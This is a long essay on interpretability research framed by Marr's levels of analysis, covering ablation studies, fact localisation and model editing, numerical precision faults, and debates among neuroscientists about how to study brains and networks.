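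If removing or changing a part impairs behaviour, researchers know that the part matters but not what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one of the brain regions involved in song disrupts singing at once. Yet after permanent damage to the region, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. A researcher who did only the first experiment might conclude that the region does what other regions actually do.

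Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is. When researchers remove some of a transformer's attention heads, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that a head does little, or that other components have taken over its work. This is why the deletion in Llama-3.1-8B did not quite settle the question of the carried 1.

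Removing several parts at once can reveal more than removing one, as it did in the network that played Space Invaders. While a mouse waits to make a learned movement, activity in part of its frontal cortex predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced this area on one side of the brain, the activity changed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the wait was over. Apparently, either side can maintain the plan and restore the other through the connections between them. Researchers who silenced only one side might have concluded that it wasn't needed.

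Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation they think a part performs, then predict what an intervention should and should not change. These predictions matter in the network that adds three numbers because removing the activity that stands for a + b would make the answer wrong, but so would removing the activity that stands for c, or anything else the later layers need. A swap that changes 6 to 13 is much harder to explain in another way.

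Hu and colleagues do not think the smallest parts always give the best explanation. They cite studies in which a network's algorithm stayed much the same during training, and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A list of components may soon be out of date, even if researchers needed it to find the algorithm.

### Where to edit a fact

A language model might continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing where a model stores such a fact did not help them choose where to edit the model to change its answer.

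"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a method called causal tracing to locate facts in a language model. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to its representation of the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activity a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings back much of the lost probability, the activity in those layers seems to carry the fact.

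Developers of editing methods had used averages of such results to choose which layers to edit. One method, ROME, changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and then edited each fact at nine layers.

Edits generally did not work better in the layers where tracing found the fact, though they should have if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

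These figures need to be interpreted carefully, because nearly all the edits worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain. On average, the edits achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer except the last. Their success is itself surprising, since it means that one can change a model's answer by editing many layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

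Hase and colleagues tried to restore the connection by making the edit more like the tracing. They kept the noise in the prompt and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing then helped predict which edits would succeed, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

A cash register shows how this can happen. Suppose the owner wants a sale of two items, priced at 3 and 4, to come to 8. She could raise one of the prices, alter the gears, or make the printer stamp 8 whenever the total is 7. Any of these would work for that sale, so success would not show where the machine adds. But they would affect other sales differently. With the altered printer, for example, items priced at 5 and 2 would also come to 8. Researchers likewise test an edit to a model on other questions. After an edit about Paris, the model should give the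 new answer to a rephrased question, and its answers about Marseille should stay the same.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the explanation behind the editing was incomplete. Researchers had found layers that affect the model's recall of facts, but had not worked out the steps by which the model produces an answer, so they may have misunderstood what those layers do. The paper compares this with research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved but understood the circuits' functions much better once they had a theory of the steps.

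This is a reasonable diagnosis, but nobody has yet confirmed it by finding the missing steps and using them to make better edits. The study counts against the view that knowing where something happens is enough to control it. It also shows that an engineer can sometimes make a successful change without knowing where the model keeps the fact. But ROME still relies on an account of the implementation. It treats a layer's weights as a memory that returns a stored value when given the right key, and uses that idea to calculate the edit.

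### How a working procedure fails

A correct algorithm can give wrong answers because of how it is implemented. Computers often store a network's numbers in 16 bits each to save memory. One common 16-bit format, half precision, can store every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the computer rounds back to 2,048, so a program that counts by adding 1 each time gets stuck there. In another 16-bit format, bfloat16, it gets stuck at 256.

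The order of the additions matters too:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

This breaks Marr's cash register rule that splitting the goods into different piles should not change the total. Under the computational account, both sums should equal 2,050. The algorithm specifies which addition comes first. But we need to know how the machine stores numbers to predict that the first sum will be wrong and that errors start at 2,048 rather than 256.

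In a trained network, rounding is more likely to matter when two answers have almost the same score. Near 2, half-precision numbers are about 0.002 apart, so scores of 2.0001 and 2.0000 both round to 2. The network might then give the wrong answer on that input and behave normally on most others.

Brains have weaknesses of their own. The neural integrator has to hold the eyes in place after a movement, but nerve cells lose their charge in a fraction of a second. In a common simplified model, the cells keep their activity going by exciting one another:

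τ dE/dt = −(1 − w)E + v

Here E is the eye-position signal, v is the scaled incoming signal, τ is the time a cell takes to lose most of its charge, and w is the strength of the feedback. If w is 1, the first term on the right disappears and the circuit integrates perfectly. If w is a little less than 1, the position signal decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w).

Suppose τ is 0.1 seconds. Reducing the strength of the feedback, w, by about 4 per cent, from 0.99 to 0.95, shortens the time constant from 10 seconds to 2. If the eyes have turned 5 degrees to the left, two seconds later they will have drifted back to 4.1 degrees with w at 0.99, and to 1.8 degrees with w at 0.95.

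We know from the computational account that this drift is a fault. But the integral contains neither τ nor w, so it can't explain why this circuit drifts or why such a small loss does so much harm. A doctor who wanted to correct the drift would need to know that the feedback had weakened.

In 2015 Valerie Hardcastle and Kiah Hardcastle pointed out that much of computational neuroscience now studies how brains fail, whereas early cognitive science described how they ought to work. They proposed that the computational level should include an account of how a system breaks down. Such an account could describe how the system fails and which patterns of failure matter to the animal, but explaining the cause would still require the lower levels. A theory of what movement is for might lead us to expect that some people would move too slowly, but not that they would do so because they had lost cells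 that supply dopamine.

### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can give identical answers and still respond differently to the same disturbance. Suppose a unit with an activity of 3 contributes 12 to the output through a weight of 4. Doubling the activity and halving the weight also gives 12. If an error then adds 1 to the unit's activity, the first arrangement gives 16 and the second gives 14. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses changes that leave a network's function intact to compare compact and expanded representations, and describes their computational trade-offs.

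In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose insides differ much more. Each network produces a single picture, one point at a time. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. Each unit inside the network also has a level of activity at every point, so researchers can display that activity as a picture too and see how the final image comes together.

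One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which networks evolved without a fixed target and gained new units and connections. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but only the evolved network built its picture from orderly parts. They call the trained network's internal structure "fractured" because it represents one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

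Symmetry shows what is at stake. A network can draw a symmetrical face by first computing

g(x) = exp(−x²)

The function g(x) gives the same result, about 0.78, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If every later step uses g(x) in place of x, the two halves of the face must match. Changing a later weight might make the eyes bigger, but it will change both equally. Another network could draw the same face using separate sets of units for the left and right eyes. Changing a weight in one of those sets would make the eyes stop matching.

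Kumar and colleagues tested real networks in a similar way, by gradually changing weights and watching how the picture changed. They report that the more orderly networks were far better at varying the underlying concepts, whereas the fractured ones tended to break regularities in the image. Comparing only the finished skulls would have given no reason to expect this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

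Whether a network uses one mechanism for all arithmetic or several affects how it learns, because it learns by changing its weights. Improving a shared mechanism should help with every problem that needs arithmetic, but if the network has separate mechanisms for sums in physics and sums in calculus, improving one may not improve the other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have separate mechanisms like these, and that this makes them worse at generalising, at creative work and at learning new things.

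Kumar and colleagues have not shown this for large models, and they do not claim that ordinary training always produces disorder. Their comparison also leaves the cause uncertain, because the evolved networks grew step by step and had no fixed target, and either difference might explain why they were more orderly. Testing their suspicion in a language model will be much harder, because its inputs are texts rather than points on a page, and nobody can show everything one of its units does in a single picture.

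## Whether brains and networks divide into three levels, and where to start

Neuroscientists disagree about how much Marr's levels help them. In 2024 the *Journal of Physiology* published a debate on the question, which the University of Cambridge had hosted for the programme "David Marr – 50 years on". Máté Lengyel argued that the levels are a useful framework. *Blueprints of the Mind*, a teaching page, describes him as a pluralist who extends Marr's insight to present-day computational neuroscience.

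His opponent was Jonathan Pillow, a neuroscientist at Princeton who used to teach the levels on summer courses. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) accepts that the levels have some value but wants neuroscientists to stop treating them as the default. He thinks Marr favoured the computational level, wrongly assumed that the levels are separate in living things, and chose the number of levels arbitrarily.

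### Favouritism and separation

Marr favoured the computational level, which he called "critically important". Pillow has noticed that talks that open with the three levels nearly always go on to recommend the computational approach, and that speakers on anatomy or biophysics rarely mention Marr. But Marr also held that a complete understanding takes all three levels, so any admirers who neglect the lower two are ignoring part of what he said. Pillow also makes a separate, more serious charge, that Marr told researchers to start in the wrong place.

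A more fundamental criticism concerns whether the levels can be separated. Marr wrote that they are "coupled, but only loosely". Pillow thinks this is true of digital computers, where students can learn what sorting is, then several ways to sort, and then how a machine carries them out. He doubts that it is true of brains, and quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that Marr must be wrong if "the connection is the computation". Pillow's other example is deep learning, where a network's architecture and learning rule often determine what it can compute.

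Movshon's objection holds for some small circuits. Suppose a cell receives the brightness at three neighbouring points, multiplies the values by 1, −2 and 1, and adds the results. For 10, 12 and 18 it gives 10 − 24 + 18, or 4, which is one of the values in Marr's edge calculation. A list of this cell's connections is also a list of the steps in its calculation.

But another circuit could reach the same answer in two stages, first finding the differences between neighbours, 2 and 6, and then subtracting one from the other. Damage to one first-stage cell in this circuit would usually spoil two results, because each difference usually contributes to two, while damage to a cell in the other circuit would spoil only one. Neither set of connections explains why sharp changes in brightness are worth finding. A researcher may have to study wiring and procedure together, but how a circuit is wired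 and what procedure it follows are still different questions.

Some systems may not divide into three levels. Pillow cites the philosopher Corey Maley's argument that the algorithm and the implementation are one level in analogue computation. For example, when a capacitor stores incoming charge, its voltage can serve as a running total, and there may be no steps to describe apart from the physics. If Maley is right, an account at two levels could be complete for such a device. How much this matters for neuroscience depends on how much of the brain works this way.

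### How many levels there are

Marr and Poggio described four levels in 1976, and Maley's argument leaves two. Poggio's 2012 list has five levels, or seven if, like Pillow, you count separately the kinds of hardware that Poggio put on one line. Naud and Longtin (2023), in *Connecting levels of analysis in the computational era*, propose observations, models, algorithms and functions as the levels. They include observations because much theoretical work now consists of finding patterns in large recordings. Pillow prefers to distinguish models that describe data from models of what would be optimal.

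Pillow also asks where to put recurrent neural networks, whose connections form loops. Some researchers assign them to the computational level, but he thinks one could plausibly argue for any of the three. He concludes that the levels aren't a useful classification.

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, had already suggested a way round this problem. He argued that moving between Marr's levels mixes two kinds of change. One is a change of grain, where we break a part into smaller parts. The other is a change of context, where we stop describing a part by its role in a larger system and describe it by itself. For example, an air valve's role in a carburettor depends on its position. The same valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them.

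McClamrock concluded that researchers have to discover how many levels of organisation each system has. A computer, for example, may run one program on top of a second, which runs on top of a third. At each of these levels, researchers can ask about the structure itself, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what carries out its simplest operations. Another program, rather than anything physical, might carry out those operations.

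*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses the example of DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from rewards. The network that processes images is part of DQN's implementation, but it also has a task, a procedure and an implementation of its own. Pillow's question about recurrent networks therefore has no single answer, because a network does not belong to one level and researchers can study it at all three.

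Psychologists had a similar dispute in 1985. Donald Broadbent thought that neural network models only showed how the brain might implement the standard theories of psychology. James McClelland and David Rumelhart replied that their networks were at the algorithmic level and were therefore alternatives to those theories. McClamrock thought the dispute was pointless because a system can have algorithms at several levels of organisation.

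The brain may not have neat levels of organisation. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes brain structures as overlapping and interacting across scales, and treats circuits and networks as simplified models. Even if that is right, Marr's questions are still worth asking.

McClamrock's solution weakens Marr's position in one way. If a brain has many levels of organisation, answering Marr's three questions about one of them will not give a complete understanding of the brain. All three of Marr's levels may still be necessary, but they are not sufficient.

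### Between the task and the procedure

Resource-rational analysis also blurs the division, because researchers use it to work out which procedure a sensible agent would use if thinking takes time and effort. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days like today, and someone has to guess whether it will rain. Always guessing rain is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who recalls one such day at random and guesses the same will happen is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Recalling three days and going with the majority raises this only to 53 per cent. If recalling a day takes much effort, it may be sensible to stop at one.

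This explanation depends on both the task, which is to be right, and the effort a mental step takes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes a similar approach in AI, where researchers ask how much text a model should generate before it answers a question.

Bradley Love, one of the critics of Bayesian models who wanted more attention to mental processes, doubts that this approach connects the levels. In *Levels of biological plausibility*, Love (2020) asks whether a sorting algorithm that fails to sort is still a sorting algorithm. He also points out that the shortcut may fit a different task better than the one it supposedly approximates. The person who recalls a single day will guess rain 60 per cent of the time, as if the task were to match the frequency of rain.

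Love is right that the guesses alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment might. If the reward for a correct guess went up, someone who was saving effort should recall more days and so guess rain more often, while someone who was matching the frequency should guess as before. The experimenter can make this prediction only by considering the task and the procedure together. Resource-rational analysis therefore makes it harder to study the two levels separately, but it gives no reason to drop either.

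A more radical view is that some behaviour has no function to explain. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, McClelland and other advocates of neural network models argue that this may be true of many aspects of human behaviour. The game-playing agent that got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory is a plausible example from AI. The attempt earned nothing, and any purpose we assigned to it would be invented.

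But to show that a behaviour has no purpose, a researcher has to know what the agent's task was and check that the behaviour didn't help with it. That is research at Marr's computational level, even if it finds no purpose. McClelland's view is a good reason not to assume that every behaviour, or every unit in a network, has a purpose.

Sometimes a system clearly has a function, but nobody can write it down. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) invite readers to try writing a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values. They say people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to express. Pillow makes a similar complaint about object recognition in general. The computational account of such a system will probably remain partial. Researchers can still find out what information the system relies on and which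 changes to an image alter its answer, as they did in the experiments on texture and shape.

### Whether training is a further level

Some schemes for describing neural networks focus on how a network came to be the way it is. In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues proposed studying brains and artificial networks in terms of their objectives, learning rules and architectures. Simon and colleagues use a similar list for deep learning and add the training data.

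Poggio's 2012 list of levels puts learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. CBMM's introduction to a podcast interview with him, *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, calls learning a "crucial fourth level". Poggio pointed out that engineers who know how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce that ability without understanding the algorithm the machine learns. Some researchers would therefore be satisfied with an account of learning alone, but Poggio thought a full understanding required all the levels.

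He used vision to show what an account of learning could add. He estimated that a single object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images as it moves, turns and changes in apparent size. By contrast, people can probably distinguish no more than about a thousand kinds of dog. A learner that first discounts changes in viewpoint should therefore need far fewer examples. Poggio suggested that this is why the visual cortex is organised in successive stages. (He was less successful in predicting which kind of machine learning would matter. In the same paper he called deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction".)

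Poggio also printed objections from two colleagues. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Joel Leibo couldn't see how anyone would completely describe a system at the "learning" level. Their comments suggest that learning is another process that Marr's questions apply to, rather than another level.

Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis of DQN supports this. They describe its goal as earning reward and its algorithm as Q-learning, a way of improving estimates of the reward each action will bring. The implementation includes the network and the software that trains it. This description explains how DQN learns, but not how the trained network recognises a ball or chooses its next move. Describing a trained network's objective, learning rule and architecture therefore can't replace analysing it at Marr's three levels.

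A network's history isn't part of what it computes or how. If two networks had identical weights, but one had been trained and the other had got its weights by coincidence, both would give the same answers by the same steps, and the same damage would have the same effect on each.

But without that history we couldn't explain why the agent in CoinRun learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Marr asked why a function suits a task, not how a system came to have that function. Biologists are used to the distinction. In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen separated questions about a behaviour's purpose and mechanism from questions about how it develops in an individual and how it evolved. Zhonghao He and colleagues list Tinbergen's framework alongside Marr's among the tools that interpretability researchers could borrow.

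Each of Marr's levels explains something the others don't. By the same standard, an account of a trained network is incomplete if it omits the training. Simon and colleagues adapt the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, suggesting that the same may be true of networks and training. That probably goes too far, since researchers have learned a great deal about how networks add numbers by examining them after training.

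### Task first or parts first

According to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, most researchers value Marr's framework but disagree about how to design research that meets its requirements. Marr begins with the task, as do Krakauer and colleagues, while Buzsáki begins with the brain. His reason, quoted by Vilas and colleagues, is that most of our words for behaviour came before neuroscience and there is "little guarantee" that they match particular brain mechanisms. A researcher looking for the mechanism of attention, for instance, might be looking for several unrelated things that share a name.

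Pillow supports Buzsáki's order with discoveries that no theory of the task had predicted. A grid cell fires when an animal reaches any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In hippocampal replay, cells that fired in sequence while an animal was running fire again in the same order while it rests. Large groups of cells in the cortex alternate between active "up" states and nearly silent "down" states.

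These examples show that recordings can reveal important things nobody was looking for, though the first two still depended on observing behaviour. The triangular pattern appears only when a researcher compares a cell's firing with the animal's location, and a researcher can recognise replay only by knowing the order in which the cells fired during the run. Up and down states are better evidence for starting with the parts, because a researcher could see them without knowing what the animal was doing. But the recordings didn't show what any of these patterns is for.

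Pillow's other evidence is the failure of Marr's own research on vision. Marr's analysis led him to zero-crossings, "blobs" and a "2½-D sketch", which records the distance and slant of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. Pillow calls these dead ends for computer vision, since programs that learn from large collections of images have overtaken them. He accepts that starting with the task works for easy problems, such as locating a sound, but thinks it fails for hard ones, such as recognising objects.

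This is strong evidence against Marr's belief that understanding a problem will usually lead researchers to the algorithm. It is weaker evidence against starting with the task. Engineers who train an image classifier also start with a task, which they specify by labelling photographs. But they don't analyse which function would suit the task and why, and researchers are still arguing about what the resulting networks recognise. And a program that recognises objects better than Marr's need not do it the way a brain does.

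Vilas and colleagues think both sides have promised too much. Supporters of brain mapping hoped that detailed maps would reveal how the brain produces its abilities, but a circuit rarely corresponds to a single function. In AI, some interpretability researchers tried to study networks "without a priori theories" by working up from the smallest parts. They still had to decide what counts as a part, and many chose single units, although networks often spread a feature over many units. Researchers who instead start with a concept and look for it in the network can also go wrong, because a different mechanism might produce the same result.

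Both sides argue from selected examples, so it is hard to say which order succeeds more often. Sometimes researchers need both orders. Love describes how molecular biologists worked upwards from the parts to explain how cells make proteins, while biochemists worked downwards, until the two groups met at RNA.

### Using each level to correct the others

Love recommends using findings at each level to narrow the possibilities at the others, as do Vilas and colleagues. Love's example is a program that sorts lists. Knowing that it sorts rules out every procedure that does something else. It also suggests timing the program on lists of different lengths, which a researcher who didn't know it sorted would have no particular reason to do. The times would help distinguish between sorting procedures. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items, needs about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000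 items and 2 million for 2,000. For quicksort, which keeps dividing a list into smaller ones, doubling the length usually little more than doubles the work.

Findings about the brain can also help rule out theories of how people think. Psychologists have two main theories of how people learn categories. In one, people store an average member, or prototype, and in the other they store individual examples. If a category's members are 2 and 10 centimetres long, a new 6-centimetre item matches the average exactly but isn't close to either example. In one experiment, people's choices didn't favour either theory, but Love and his colleagues found that changes in brain activity followed the example-based model more closely.

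Love adds that nobody could have invented either theory from brain scans alone. Researchers could use the scans to choose between the theories only because psychologists had already proposed both. The comparison also depended on assuming that changes in a model's internal state should show up as changes in brain activity, which is more plausible for neighbouring levels than for distant ones.

Earlier examples from neural networks show the same pattern.

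| Level | Finding | What it rules out at another level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | A program puts lists in order | Every procedure that does not sort | Which sorting procedure it uses |
| Algorithmic | A network predicts a planet's path by fitting an ellipse | That it computes the path correctly when a passing star disturbs the planet | Which units fit the ellipse |
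| Implementation | GPT-2 has no access to the third number while processing the second | That it adds those two numbers at that point | Whether it adds the first two there |

Vilas and colleagues work through a longer example, how a language model recalls facts. At the computational level, they define the task as completing a triple. Given "France, capital, ___", the model should supply "Paris".

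The algorithm they consider raises the scores of words associated with the subject and of words associated with the relation, combines the scores, and picks the word with the highest total. If "France" adds 3 to both "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" adds 2 to both "Paris" and "Rome", then the algorithm picks "Paris", which has a total of 5.

They add a level for basic operations, much like the one Marr dropped, between the algorithm and the implementation. Here the operation is the kind of memory that the editing method ROME assumes, and at the implementation level they identify the layers that could provide it.

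Each part of this account limits the others. A definition of the task can't be right if it requires something a transformer can't compute. If the proposed algorithm is right, the model should still favour capitals after researchers remove what "France" contributes, but it should have trouble choosing between them.

Suppose they do this and the model still confidently answers "Paris". The algorithm may be wrong, they may have removed the wrong activity, or another part of the model may have compensated. Vilas and colleagues recommend revising every level when the account of one changes, but a mismatch doesn't show which account to change first. The researchers would need experiments that distinguish these possibilities, such as checking whether any information about France still reaches the later layers.

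It is also ambiguous when a system's behaviour doesn't match a proposed function. McClamrock points out that we would still call a machine an adder if it failed only on extraordinarily large numbers, but probably not if it failed on every sum above 7. He doubts there is a general rule for how closely a system must match its description. It therefore helps to find out where the errors begin and what they have in common. If they start at a number the hardware can't store, the implementation is probably at fault.

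This flexibility means a researcher could always protect a favourite theory by blaming another level. To prevent this, Vilas and colleagues propose what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a theory would probably fail if it were wrong. They suggest comparing a trained network with an untrained one, and trying methods on systems whose design is already known. The flexible mappings that fitted an algorithm to networks with random weights do not meet this standard.

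Poggio recommended something similar before he worked with Marr. In a 1976 paper, he and Reichardt argued that researchers need to study nervous systems at all levels at the same time. Poggio later said that this idea had almost disappeared from the version he wrote with Marr, and that it was time to emphasise the connections between levels again.

### What one study can cover

Studying all levels at once is a reasonable aim for a field but not for a single experiment. Naud and Longtin suggest dividing the work. Physiologists would make the observations, physicists would build models of them, and engineers would supply algorithms. Philosophers and psychologists would help describe the functions. They warn that people from different fields take years to understand one another's language and goals.

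Researchers can make this easier by saying which level they are addressing. Hamrick and Mohamed consider the criticism that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could mean that DQN has the wrong goal, because the game rewards it only for points and not for learning about objects, or that its network is badly suited to representing objects. Defending DQN against one of these criticisms when the critic meant the other will only add to the confusion.

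People may disagree about which level a claim belongs to, as Broadbent did with McClelland and Rumelhart. Hamrick and Mohamed welcome such disagreements because they expose hidden assumptions. That seems right, as long as people go on to discuss what the system does and how, and don't just argue about the level.

A study of one level can be excellent without mentioning the others. Vilas and colleagues think even an explanation with gaps is worth testing, as long as researchers keep in mind the fuller explanation it is meant to contribute to.
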